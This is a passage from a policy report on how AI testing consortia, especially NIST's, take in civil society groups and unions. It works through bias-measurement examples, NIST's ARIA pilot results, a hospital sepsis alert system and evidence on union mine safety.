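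The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Collaboration* page describes "project-based, small-scale, in-depth collaboration" among industry, academia and research institutes. The consortium reports to the government and advises it on technology and policy, and the government gives it policy direction. This description does not include civil society or unions, and the institute does not explain how it picks members. A group of 24 can work more closely on shared projects than a group of 200, but it covers a narrower range of organisations. That may well suit building a test of Korean-language models, but it is less suited to deciding which harms to test for, because no member speaks for the people harmed.

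Australia separates technical testing from the representation of interest groups. Its AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025, is part of a government department and has no consortium of members. According to the institute's *About us* page, its partners are mostly technical: the national science agency CSIRO, the Australian Signals Directorate and other intelligence bodies, AI companies and foreign institutes. A separate body, the National AI Centre, leads engagement with industry and the public. Civil society has one route to the institute through the AI Safety Forum, a gathering that the institute sponsors and that researchers, officials and companies also attend.

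Government, employers and unions have their own forum for discussing AI, separate from the institute. In the launch announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton), Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the government was working with "industry, business, unions and civil society" on the safe uptake of AI. He was describing the government's general approach, not seats at the institute. The national union federation, the ACTU, seemed content with this. In *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025), its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, called the institute "an important first step" towards making developers and users of AI comply with Australian law, and did not ask for a formal role in it.

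The Australian arrangement benefits unions because they meet employers and ministers as one of three parties instead of as one member among 222. Its weakness is that the forum is separate from the institute. If a union learns that a scheduling system is wearing out warehouse staff, someone from the forum has to tell the people who design tests, and the institute's account of its partners does not show who would.

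The European Union has gone furthest in requiring balanced membership by law. Article 67 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates an advisory forum to give technical advice to the European Commission and to the board of national representatives that helps apply the Act. The Commission appoints the members and must choose a balanced mix from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia. It must also balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and large firms. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and the three European standards organisations have permanent seats. The article does not mention unions, but the Act's preamble counts the "social partners" (employers' organisations and unions) as part of civil society.

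Unlike the American procedure, a rule of this kind gives a neglected group a basis for objecting. But it is looser than it sounds. Its main test is whether commercial and non-commercial interests are balanced. In October 2026 the US consortium had 112 commercial members and 76 others, so 36 more non-commercial members would make the numbers equal. All 36 could be universities, which already make up more than half of the 76. The consortium could then claim to be balanced with no unions and only seven civil society organisations. A rule would have to name people who know about working conditions or housing discrimination to guarantee them a place.

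## Civil society groups and the measurement of bias

When the US consortium launched in February 2024, its civil society members said more about whom AI tests should protect than about how to run them. In NIST's page of member statements, *AISIC Member Perspectives*, the Leadership Conference Education Fund and UnidosUS described their hopes for the consortium but no tests they would bring to it. The Education Fund called it a "crucial opportunity" to protect individual civil rights. UnidosUS wanted affected communities to have "a powerful seat at the table" and hoped the consortium would turn principles such as fairness into working standards.

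Data & Society and Taraaz were more specific. Data & Society wanted a sociotechnical approach "from the earliest stages". Under that approach, a test of a hiring system would also cover the recruiters who act on its scores. Taraaz, which works on technology and human rights, offered adversarial testing (red-teaming), tests in several languages, analysis of public purchasing, and human rights impact assessments. Such an assessment identifies whose rights a system could harm, and how badly, ideally before anyone uses it. The language tests would probably be the easiest to turn into a NIST method, since testers could ask a chatbot the same questions in English and Persian and check whether the Persian answers are worse.

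These publicity statements, each about a paragraph long, do not show what any group later contributed. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms for bias, also joined, so non-profits were not the only members who knew about bias. Civil society groups could more plausibly add knowledge of uses that developers do not test. Shieh and Monroe-White reviewed ten audits that AI companies had carried out on themselves, and found that real-world uses in fields such as education and public policy were notably absent. None of the four groups was still a member in October 2026.

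### Turning a complaint into a test

Suppose a civil rights group keeps hearing from women whom an employer's AI screening system has turned down. The complaints alone do not show bias, because the system turns down men too. To find out, someone has to make five choices:

- The decision to examine. A hiring system may score CVs, rank candidates and choose whom to interview, and women could do well at one stage and badly at the next.
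- The groups to compare. Women and men are the obvious pair, but the problem might affect only mothers returning to work, or only women from one ethnic group.
- The data. Records of real applicants show what happened. Invented CVs that differ only in the name isolate the effect of the name, but miss everything else that differs between real applicants.
- The measure. It could be the share of each group that the system selects, or the share of good candidates that it wrongly rejects.
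- The threshold. Two groups almost never have identical results, so someone has to decide how large a gap matters.

An advocacy group can probably help most with choosing which decision to test for bias and which groups to compare, because it knows where people run into trouble. A statistician can help more with choosing the data and the measure.

Now for some numbers. The system selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of the two selection rates is:

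0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Under a 1978 guideline from four federal agencies, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure works against a group. The employer would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.80.

Suppose 15 of the women are Latinas, and the system selected only one of them. An analyst might leave them out because 15 people seem too few for reliable statistics. The system selected 41 of the other 85 women, or 48%, so the ratio rises to just over 0.80 and the employer passes. Including the Latinas would bring the ratio back below 0.80, but the total would still not show that their selection rate was 7%. A group like UnidosUS would have good reason to ask for that figure separately.

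Another measure, the share of qualified people selected, shows no gap between men and women. Suppose the employer's records list 70 of the men and 50 of the women as qualified. The system selects 56 of the qualified men and 40 of the qualified women, which is 80% of each group. It also selects four men and two women listed as unqualified, which brings the totals back to 60 and 42.

| What the analyst compares | Men | Women | Ratio |
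|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.70 |
| All applicants except Latinas | 60 of 100 (60%) | 41 of 85 (48%) | 0.80 |
| Latinas against all men | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 0.11 |
| Applicants rated as qualified | 56 of 70 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 1.00 |

Whether the last row clears the employer depends on who did the rating. If the managers underrated women, and ten of the women the system rejected were qualified, then the system selected only 40 of 60 qualified women, or 67%, and the gap reappears. If the ratings are sound, the employer faces a dilemma. To reach the four-fifths mark without favouring qualified women over equally qualified men, it would have to select eight unqualified women instead of two. Much of the political argument over bias testing is about which of these two situations is more common.

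The ratio also does not account for sample size. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 90. With 50 of each, selecting 30 men and 21 women gives the same ratio of 0.70, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in 14. A group that brings NIST a few complaints may be right about the pattern but have too few cases to show it.

### Where the four-fifths guideline stands

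US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which NIST (2022) summarised. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group, as in the hiring example. NIST added that regulators and courts had no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias across consumer finance, housing and employment.

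A low ratio does not settle a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The applicants must first show that a particular practice caused the gap. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, thinks this law suits AI well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures "what the job requires".

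The four-fifths figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal government is now dismantling. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that the guidelines were "still in effect today" but concluded that they were unlawful. On this reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and disparate impact matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination. A ratio of 0.70 would then be much weaker initial evidence of discrimination, though statistics could still be one piece of evidence of intent. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

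The agencies have begun to follow it. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Those dates were estimates. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and courts might keep using the guidelines' methods. But a NIST task group that adopted the four-fifths figure today would be using a threshold that the government's own lawyers reject.

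The data are becoming scarcer too. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC had estimated that the reports cost employers about $273 million a year. They covered employees, not applicants, so nobody could have used them to calculate the ratio in the example. A separate proposal on the EEOC's agenda matters more for testing hiring systems, because it would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such records, an outside group could show that women are complaining, but not how many applied.

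### NIST's own account of bias, and ARIA

NIST had a broader idea of bias than the four-fifths ratio well before it set up the consortium. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST publication, sorted its sources into three categories, all of which could be present in the hiring example:

- Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, whether or not anyone intends it. The employer may have promoted few women in the past, so its records of "successful" staff mostly describe men.
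- Statistical and computational bias comes from the data and the model. The training data may contain too few women for the system to judge their CVs well.
- Human bias comes from the people who build or use the system. Recruiters may trust its ranking too much to check it.

The ratio shows the combined effect of all three, but not which one to fix. Retraining the model on more women's CVs would not stop recruiters from looking only at its top ten names.

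Civil society had a say in this work without belonging to any consortium. In 2021 Elham Tabassi of NIST said that the agency wanted to involve psychologists, sociologists, legal experts and "people from marginalized communities". The American Civil Liberties Union submitted comments on the draft that September (ACLU, 2021). According to RTInsights' *NIST*, Reva Schwartz, who led the research, later said that comments from a wide range of people had emphasised factors beyond the technology itself. She did not say which comments changed the text, but her account suggests that a group can reach NIST's drafters by submitting comments.

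The 2022 publication gave guidance but no finished test. NIST's later programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), is meant to measure what happens when people use a system. The pilot tested AI applications with fixed prompts, red-teaming, and field tests in which people used them much as they would at home. NIST published the results in November 2025 (NIST, 2025).

The pilot tested applications on everyday tasks instead of sensitive ones. One had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. Another planned trips, to test whether it would confidently invent facts. The third planned meals around a user's diet, which NIST treated as a stand-in for "risks related to AI personalization such as harmful bias". It failed if, for example, it gave a recipe with nuts to someone with a nut allergy.

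NIST combined the judgements of trained annotators with testers' own answers to questionnaires. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because each had a different task. But each application's results varied greatly with the kind of test. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts and much better with ordinary users, while the television guide did worst in the field. A developer that ran only fixed prompts could miss a problem or exaggerate one.

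Users and experts also disagreed. In field testing, the television guide's risk score was 5.00 based on users' answers and 3.58 based on annotators' ratings. The meal planner scored 2.03 from users and 3.56 from annotators. These results modestly support asking the people who use a system, though they will not always notice more than experts do.

The pilot did not measure bias between groups. These scores all measure validity and reliability, which is roughly whether the output did what the task required. Measuring bias would require a comparison, such as whether the planner fails to follow a halal diet more often than a vegetarian one. Bias would also be harder to judge than spoilers and recipes, and even with those, annotators could not tell whether the application had broken its rules in 111 of 964 uncalibrated risk judgements.

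Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of Humane Intelligence, co-wrote the 2024 evaluation plan for the ARIA pilot when Humane Intelligence was a member of the consortium. This is a rare visible link between a civil society member and a NIST test, though Chowdhury may have worked on the plan separately from the consortium. One of the consortium's current task groups is meant to develop tools for ARIA, so the consortium could still work on bias through the programme.

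### The March 2025 agreement and "ideological bias"

In March 2025 NIST revised the agreement that consortium members sign. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired report, lists the changes. NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also cut references to tools for tracing the origin of content and labelling synthetic content. According to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025), the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs.

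Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that NIST had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics, though disputes over science and politics were not new there.

The Trump administration argues that developers have built contested political views into their products and called it fairness. Its standard example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced historically inaccurate pictures of Black and Asian men as founding fathers of the United States. Google apologised and explained that the system had overcorrected for diversity. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) acknowledged that some studies have found popular chatbots give left-of-centre answers to certain policy questions. A consistent bias could matter a great deal if millions of people rely on these systems,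 and a government has good reason not to buy a biased one. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy chatbots with a partisan bias, and promised to deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality".

There is also a legal argument, which the Office of Legal Counsel made about employment in general. If a gap between groups can make an employer liable, the employer has a reason to close the gap by considering race or sex, which is itself discrimination. The office's example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white candidates did better on a promotion exam and the city had to either risk a lawsuit or throw out the results. The city threw them out, and the Supreme Court later held that doing so was unlawful. The same pressure exists in the hiring example if the employer's ratings are sound, and an AI developer could respond by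 adjusting scores according to sex.

Critics answer that much fairness research measures plain faults in a product. Smith and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. For varieties other than standard American and standard British, comprehension was 9% lower, demeaning content was 25% worse and condescension was 15% worse. Someone who has to use a chatbot to claim public benefits would get poorer service because of how they write. In another study, they asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts. Only 16% of the images included women, although women hold about 44% of those jobs in the United States. This is also a factual error, in the opposite direction from Gemini's. Smith argues that calling such research ideological is itself a political stance.

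The critics also doubt that the government can define the bias it wants to remove. The July order's definition of partisan bias names diversity programmes, critical race theory and "transgenderism", all targets of the right. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, wondered whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination would now count as political. Few of the commentators who had attacked Gemini responded when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced antisemitic tirades that same month.

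Each side's examples are stronger than its principles. Scholars told NPR, in a report that Michigan Public carried, that there was no proof that any major chatbot had been intentionally designed to give liberal answers. That may be true, but critics of hiring systems think discrimination can be harmful without being intentional, and a political tilt could be too. Conversely, the administration's lawyers hold that unequal results between racial groups matter only as evidence of intent, yet the administration objects to chatbots largely because of what they produce.

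Researchers could test for political bias in much the same way as any other bias. They could ask a chatbot to argue for and against the same gun law, or to write a joke about a politician from each party, and compare how often it refuses. They would still have to choose the groups, the measure and the threshold, and defend those choices to people who disagree. A measurement agency could do this alongside tests for bias by race, sex and dialect. The weak point of the March 2025 agreement is that NIST added political bias while dropping its request for expertise in the other kinds, without publicly showing that political bias was more urgent or easier to measure.

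Members now have less room to argue about this in public, because the 2026 amendment limits what they may say about the consortium. They can send NIST a draft op-ed for review and clearance before they publish it. NIST has not said whether the amendment applies to a group's own research on bias. An organisation that relies mainly on public criticism might decide not to join because of this uncertainty.

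### What BENGAL covers

One of the renamed consortium's six task groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), still has "bias" in its name. Consortium members in the group will work with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. NIST lists the group's subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The aim is to let intelligence analysts use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with confidence.

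Bias was a more prominent part of IARPA's original programme. In IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023), the agency wanted applications that "avoid unwarranted biases and toxic outputs". After IARPA had chosen its research teams, its director, Rick Muller, still spoke of studying how bias effects get into AI models, MeriTalk reported. The later programme page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, no longer mentions unwarranted biases. It describes a two-year effort beginning in 2026 with three topics:

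- detecting false or misleading output without making the model worse at drawing correct inferences
- stopping users from piecing together secrets out of harmless facts, and making models "unlearn" sensitive information
- getting reliable answers from sources that are incomplete, biased or deliberately corrupted

In the last of these topics, "biased" describes the documents that an analyst gives the model, not the model's treatment of different people. IARPA's main research teams come from IBM and four universities, and Los Alamos National Laboratory helps test their work.

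A civil society member could still contribute to BENGAL. Intelligence analysts want summaries of material in many languages, and a model that misreads a dialect will mislead them. ChatGPT similarly served some English speakers worse than others. Someone with Taraaz's experience of multilingual testing could help to find such errors. But the test would measure whether the analyst got the right answer. If an error led officials to suspect an innocent person, the results would not show the harm to that person unless someone had included it in the measure.

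## Labour unions and the effects of AI at work

Staff who use a workplace AI system learn within days which errors keep coming back, how long it takes to check the output, and what they have to do to get the job done when the system is wrong. A developer can test the same system thoroughly without learning what it is like to use on a twelve-hour shift.

An employer may never hear about some of the problems AI causes at work, because the workers' own fixes hide them. Suppose a scheduling program gives warehouse workers two minutes to fetch any item, even from the top shelves. Some workers keep up by climbing the racks instead of waiting for a ladder. The employer's records show that they meet the target, so the program looks accurate. The workers know that two minutes is too short, but they have little reason to tell a manager because they are breaking a safety rule. They might tell a union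 representative, who can raise the problem without naming anyone.

Unions also hear how monitoring affects workers. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, complains in its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), of employers whose systems punish workers for not smiling enough or for taking a bathroom break, and push others to work at an unsafe pace. It links such systems to stress, injuries and burnout. The statement gives no figures or sources for these claims, so it is better evidence of what unions worry about than of how common the problems are.

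### A sepsis warning system, from the test to the ward

One unusually well-documented workplace system estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and can alert staff when the risk is high. Patients do better if doctors catch sepsis early. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

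In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked those reports against alert counts from Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks after their first covid-19 cases, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before those cases, but daily alerts had risen 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

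The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but this did not mean that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which left them with sicker patients, and the researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct.

The model was inaccurate, but the nurses were badly placed to see it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* cites an outside evaluation in which the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Anyone on the ward notices frequent alarms, but someone has to review many patients' records to discover that the model misses two in three cases.

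Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Its main test score was the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then tracked the model's performance across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found scores of 0.82 to 0.92, which supports Epic's figures.

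Staff could still reasonably complain about false alarms, because sepsis is rare. In the Michigan data, about 41 of every 1,000 patients developed it. With the threshold set to catch 60% of those patients, the model also flagged about 17% of the other 959:

- Correct flags: 41 × 0.60 ≈ 25
- False flags: 959 × 0.17 ≈ 163
- Share of flags that are correct: 25 ÷ (25 + 163) ≈ 13%

The best of the four health systems reached 26%. These figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes, so the same patient can set off several alerts. If each score is counted separately, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for each true one, a rate it describes as probably unsustainable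 for hospitals.

Hospitals can reduce the burden of alerts on staff. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. *Alert to Action* reports that at Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, nurses worked with doctors and technical staff on the tools built around the model. Only patients in the two highest of four risk groups set off an alert that interrupts staff.

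The Michigan nurses' complaint would be easy to turn into a test. A tester could report how many alerts a nurse gets per shift and what share of them are correct. A hospital choosing between two models with similar accuracy scores would want both figures, and a worker organisation in a consortium could press testers to report them.

But the reports at Michigan came from nursing staff, and the published account does not mention a union. A well-run hospital can collect such complaints itself. A union's advantage is probably that it hears from members at hospitals with different owners, so it can tell whether a fault is local or occurs wherever the product is used. Its public statements are less useful to a tester. Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, accused hospital executives of rushing in "untested, unregulated AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over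 Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). That description doesn't fit the second sepsis model, which both Epic and outside researchers tested, although its headline score left out the burden on staff.

### The AFL-CIO Technology Institute and the 2025 principles

The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the labour body that NIST listed as a provisional member in 2024, is a policy organisation. The AFL-CIO, which represents nearly 15 million workers, says its president, Liz Shuler, created the institute in 2021. The institute's stated aim is to put working people's knowledge and interests at the centre of "the innovation economy" (the AFL-CIO's *Technology Institute* page). Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* reported that in 2023 the institute's staff were looking for contract language that would stop AI from destroying jobs, and that their research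 also informed the federation's lobbying.

The consortium was not the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's only way into government. Amanda Ballantyne also sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal panel, while she was the institute's executive director, according to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute* (Smith, 2026) reports that the institute appointed Lauren McFerran, a former head of the National Labor Relations Board, in February 2026. McFerran's background is better suited to bargaining and legislation than to designing benchmarks.

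The AFL-CIO published its eight AI principles on 15 October 2025. The fifth, on worker input into research and development, is closest to a consortium's work. The federation argues that botched technology usually results from developers and employers ignoring workers, who know what a job needs better than "a distant engineer". It wants publicly funded AI research to be required to involve unions from the start.

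A testing body could help with some of the federation's other principles. The federation wants employers to test AI systems before and during use, and to have a person review automated decisions about matters such as pay and discipline. It also wants workers to be free to overrule an AI system without retaliation, especially where lives are at stake. Testers could study how often workers are right when they disagree with the system.

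NIST wrote the consortium's founding notice two years before these principles, so it could not have been responding to them. Still, setting the two documents side by side gives a fair idea of how much of the unions' agenda the consortium could have taken up:

| AFL-CIO principle (2025) | Nearest subject in NIST's 2023 notice |
|---|---|
| Labour rights and collective bargaining | None |
| Limits on harmful uses at work, including surveillance | None by name, though general testing methods could apply |
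| Copyright and control of one's own voice and likeness | Authenticating digital content |
| Worker-centred training | Workforce skills |
| Worker voice in research and development | Human-AI teaming, and the consortium's joint research |
| Transparency and accountability | Explainability |
| Government purchasing of AI | None |
| Civil rights and democracy | Fairness, and authenticating digital content |

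Some of these matches are loose. The unions want apprenticeships and retraining for people whose jobs change, which goes well beyond the skills in managing and testing AI that NIST had in mind. NIST's request for expertise in economic analysis could have covered worker displacement, though the notice does not mention it.

NIST had a good reason to leave out bargaining, since negotiating contracts is not a measurement agency's job. That reason doesn't apply to surveillance or displacement, which can both be measured. A tester could check how often a monitoring system marks care workers as idle while they comfort patients. An economist could track which tasks an employer gives to AI and what happens to the people who used to do them. The notice didn't rule out such work, though NIST later cut its list of expertise, which left unions with less basis for it.

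### Coal mines and the effect of unions on safety

There is little good evidence that worker organisations reduce hazards, and the most detailed study here is of coal mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union underground mines in the United States, using quarterly records from 2,645 mines from 1993 to 2010. The union mines were on average more than three times as large, so Morantz adjusted for size, as well as age, productivity, past injuries, past penalties and several other differences.

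Injury counts are a treacherous measure of safety. A miner who is afraid of the boss may keep quiet about a bad back, while a union may encourage members to report one, or even to exaggerate it. Hardly anyone can hide a crushed hand, and nobody can hide a death. Morantz therefore compared four outcomes that differ in how much reporting habits can distort them:

| Outcome | Room for distortion | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
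|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as repetitive strain | Most | 35% more |
| All injuries | Considerable | 15% more |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and burns | Little | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | Least | 65% fewer |

Traumatic injuries plausibly fell by 14% to 32%, and deaths by 29% to 83%. The range for deaths is wide because the data included only 353 deaths. Most likely, union mines were safer and also more willing to report minor injuries.

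The study was not an experiment, and Morantz could not account for differences in the miners' age, experience or pay. However, dangerous mines may be more likely to unionise, in which case the study underestimates the safety benefit of unions. Among the 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period, traumatic injuries did not differ significantly between union and non-union years, although deaths were still much lower in union years in the models that produced an estimate. Morantz put little weight on this comparison because at least half of those mines had gone through an upheaval around the same time, such as a change of owner or a collapse in production.

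Coal mining since the 1990s may also be an unusually favourable case. Most studies of mines in the 1970s and 1980s found either no benefit from unions or more reported injuries at union mines. Most studies of other industries have not found a significant reduction in accidents.

The part of the study about reporting is probably the most useful to a measurement consortium. If unionised workers report more, a workplace with many recorded AI failures may just be one where people feel free to complain. An agency that ranked AI systems by the number of complaints would penalise products whose users speak up. A union in the consortium could warn the drafters about this and help them choose outcomes that are harder to hide, such as serious injuries rather than all incidents.

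The fall in deaths is a much weaker guide to what unions could achieve in an AI consortium. The United Mine Workers' local safety committees inspected mines, accompanied the federal inspectors who enforced binding rules, and under their contract could shut down a dangerous section in extreme cases. A labour member of NIST's consortium has no right to inspect a warehouse or switch off its scheduling system, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. Within one mine, the miners' union could meet all four conditions for a member to change results. A consortium member can supply knowledge and speak up, but depends on others to write the test and act on it.

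Time and staff matter too. The difference in traumatic injuries was small and uncertain until 1998, and about a third after that. It was greatest in the largest mines. Morantz favours the explanation that the union needed years to train enough members to use their safety rights well. By that standard, one national institute with a provisional seat would have had little chance of showing results within two years, even if everyone had welcomed it.

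### Evidence on consulting workers about AI

Research on consulting workers about AI is at a much earlier stage. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses a case study of Deutsche Telekom, the German telecoms company, to argue that stronger worker rights push employers to use AI alongside skilled staff instead of replacing them. The case can illustrate how that works, but it cannot show what the company would have done without those rights. The brief also attributes the effect partly to legal minimum standards and collective bargaining, which are much stronger than a seat on a technical panel.

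Poydock and Sanders make a related case in the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026 in a series with the Technology Institute. They argue that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won contracts that limit surveillance and protect against displacement. Those contracts are decent evidence that unions can change an employer's rules, but nobody seems to have determined, as Morantz did for mines, whether the new rules led to fewer injuries or errors.

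The sepsis alerts are therefore the best remaining evidence on detection. Nurses noticed a problem, a hospital acted within weeks, and a count across four health systems later supported them. But this is a single case that became well known partly because they were right, and nobody has counted the complaints about workplace AI that turned out to be wrong.

### Whom unions speak for, and what they want

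Unions represent a small minority of the American workers whom AI could affect. Bloomberg Law reported that about 11% of construction workers and 5.9% of other private-sector workers were union members in 2025. A consortium that relied on unions alone would hear a lot from nurses and teachers but very little from staff in workplaces without a union, who may have the least protection.

Unions also disagree with each other about data centres. The building trades want them because their members build them, and their federation has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft. The electrical workers' union told its members to lobby Congress against a moratorium on building data centres, while National Nurses United endorsed one. The AFL-CIO has to accommodate both positions when it gives labour's view of the AI industry.

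How broadly a union needs to represent workers depends on what the consortium wants from it. Nurses at one hospital can be enough to identify a fault they have seen. But the consortium needs people who can speak for all the affected workers when it decides how fast a warehouse worker should have to move, or which of 50 faults to fix first. Some proposals would give more workers a say. For example, the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* looks at industry-wide bargaining and at boards that set standards for an industry.

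Critics also suspect that unions use safety as an argument for keeping jobs. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called a tech industry trade group, said the AFL-CIO's efforts would "only lead to slower wage and economic growth". He accused the federation of a "Luddite-inspired campaign" and wanted it to push for better programmes for displaced workers instead.

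The unions say openly that they want to protect jobs. In *Resolution 7* (2026), passed at its June convention, the AFL-CIO promised to use all available tools to prevent job losses. It also asked for a stronger safety net for workers whom AI displaces, which is close to what Atkinson recommended. Shuler rejects what she calls "the false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights. The Stand, a union news site, addressed the comparison with the Luddites in *Claiming workers’ seat at the AI table* (2025). It noted that smashing machines had not kept them out of factories, and asked what the mill workers might have achieved by negotiating over the machines.

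The practical risk for a testing body is selective reporting. A union has more reason to publicise the faults of a system that replaces its members than those of one that makes their work easier, while companies have reason to play down the faults of their own products. A consortium can handle both by asking for claims that others can check, as researchers did by counting the sepsis alerts. This works less well for a claim such as "this system makes the job worse", which may be true but is much harder to measure.

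### Bargaining and legislation in 2026

Unions may have better uses for their time than joining a consortium. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that at the June convention Chrissy Lynch, who leads the AFL-CIO in Massachusetts, dismissed an executive order on AI by California's governor as "just more research, and what we need is action". Her complaint also fits NIST's consortium, whose members do joint research and write voluntary guidance, although she was not talking about NIST. By contrast, a union contract can ban a monitoring system, and a law can do the same for workers without a union.

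The federation has worked mostly in that direction in 2026. Its June resolution calls for worker-centred laws in every state and demands that employers in both the private and public sectors bargain over AI. AFSCME, the public employees' union, complained in its August resolution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), that many officials were using AI as an excuse to cut services and jobs.

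In the spring, the Technology Institute and three other organisations led a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The signatories, listed in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), include Data & Society and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both original members of the consortium. They wanted federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. They were responding partly to an executive order of December 2025, in which President Trump sought to stop states from regulating AI.

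By September, union leaders were supporting a bill from Senator Mark Kelly that would tax large technology companies to pay for job training and a stronger safety net. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists endorsements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and from Gina Raimondo, who had launched the consortium as Commerce Secretary.

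Bargaining and legislation look like better routes than a consortium seat for disputes over displacement and surveillance, which are mostly about what employers may do. Australian unions take such matters to a forum with employers and ministers, outside the country's AI Safety Institute. Unions have a stronger case for a consortium seat when the dispute is about whether a system works. The AFL-CIO wants employers to test AI before and during use, and if a law required this, someone would have to write the tests. If no one who has worked with such systems helps write them, a hospital model could pass on its accuracy score alone, no matter how often it interrupts nurses.

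## Universities and research integrity

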